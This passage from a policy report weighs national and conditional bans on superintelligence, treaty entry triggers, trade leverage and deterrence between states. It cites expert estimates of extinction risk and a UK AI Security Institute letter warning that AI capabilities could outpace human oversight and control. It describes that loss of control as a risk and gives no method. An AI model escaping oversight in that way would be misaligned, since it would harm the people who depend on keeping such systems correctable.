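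A leader that stopped would also have limited time to persuade others. In Gan's main example, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because without the leader's new discoveries it has to rely more on its own research. A rival with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of China's progress, but they suggest that an American ban would have to produce an agreement within about a year, which is less time than treaties usually take.

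According to an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, any pause would be unlikely to last, because each side would fear that the other was secretly continuing. The article recommends restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force. These are easier to agree on, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

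### How large the danger is

Published estimates of the danger are personal judgements, because nobody has data on how often superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

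In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The letter is good evidence that campaigners are not the only people with this concern. The Institute gave no percentage, however, and the letter does not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

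Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. The same systems that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, and others might help with climate change or an approaching asteroid. The reply supports government standards and testing, but not a ban. Its objection is strong against a pause on all large models, like the one in the American bill, but weaker against a narrow ban on superintelligence, which would still let researchers use specialised AI to design vaccines.

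A person who puts the danger from frontier AI at one in a million will oppose a ban even if every country joins it. Someone can think the danger is as high as 10 per cent and still need not support a ban in one country alone, since it could make matters worse if the work moved to a less careful developer.

### Bans that depend on what others do

Legislators can reduce the disadvantage of acting first by making a ban conditional. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. A statute could include a similar condition, taking effect only once other countries had passed the same ban.

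If a ban takes effect only once enough countries have joined, the choice of trigger is crucial. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect once 55 countries that produced at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined. For AI, the United States alone could satisfy a trigger of 55 per cent of computing power. A trigger of 90 per cent would require both the United States and China, so either could block the ban for ever. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has this problem. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still have not.

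A conditional ban that never takes effect would create no inspectors and change no company's plans. Parliament could avoid this by splitting the law so that chip registration, reporting of large training runs and inspection powers begin at once, and only the ban waits for other countries. If they never followed, Britain would still have better information about its developers.

A country could also ban superintelligence immediately and suspend the ban if a rival tried to build it. The threat to resume development might deter cheating, and the pauses in Gan's model depend on that threat. But the government would need good intelligence about foreign projects, and companies that wanted the ban lifted would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. The conditions for lifting a ban can also be too demanding. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses ending restrictions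 once countries have created a joint, monitored AI project, but warns that this might require unprecedented coordination and might never happen.

A country can use trade conditions to press others to adopt similar restrictions. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost its suppliers. The export clause in Sanders's data centre bill would use American chips in the same way, and Sanders and Casar would make export controls part of a worldwide policy against superintelligence. Such conditions can work on countries that depend on imports. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the United Arab Emirates accepted terms such as limits on technology cooperation with China in exchange for American AI. Trade conditions would have less effect on China, which is already under American export controls and makes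 its own chips. Britain has no product comparable to American chips that it could withhold.

Both superintelligence bills include a duty to seek a treaty. This places almost no burden on a country, but it can only oblige ministers to try. Andy Burnham is attempting to negotiate without first imposing a ban. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. This approach keeps British developers in the country, but Burnham will be asking other governments for restraint that he has not yet imposed at home, although his proposals so far do not include a capability limit that would require such restraint.

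### Deterrence between states

A government could also threaten to sabotage foreign projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to do. Their scheme doesn't require any country to ban its own research first, whereas Miotti wants both the ban and the threat.

A ban at home could make a threat against foreign data centres easier for other countries to accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains that foreign governments may fear that the United States would use powerful AI to gain a permanent advantage and endanger their survival. If the United States threatened Chinese data centres while building superintelligence itself, China would reasonably assume that the United States wanted to win. The same threat would look more like an attempt to prevent a disaster if it came from a country that had stopped its own developers and let inspectors confirm it.

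Deterrence still requires a government to detect a secret project in time and to risk a war over it. Britain could not credibly threaten the United States or China by itself. Governments would also have less time to respond if countries kept adding chips during a pause. In Gan's main example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls by more than half in the first two years of a pause. Countries that rely on deterrence would therefore also have to limit the growth of computing power, or accept that each year they would have less time to act.
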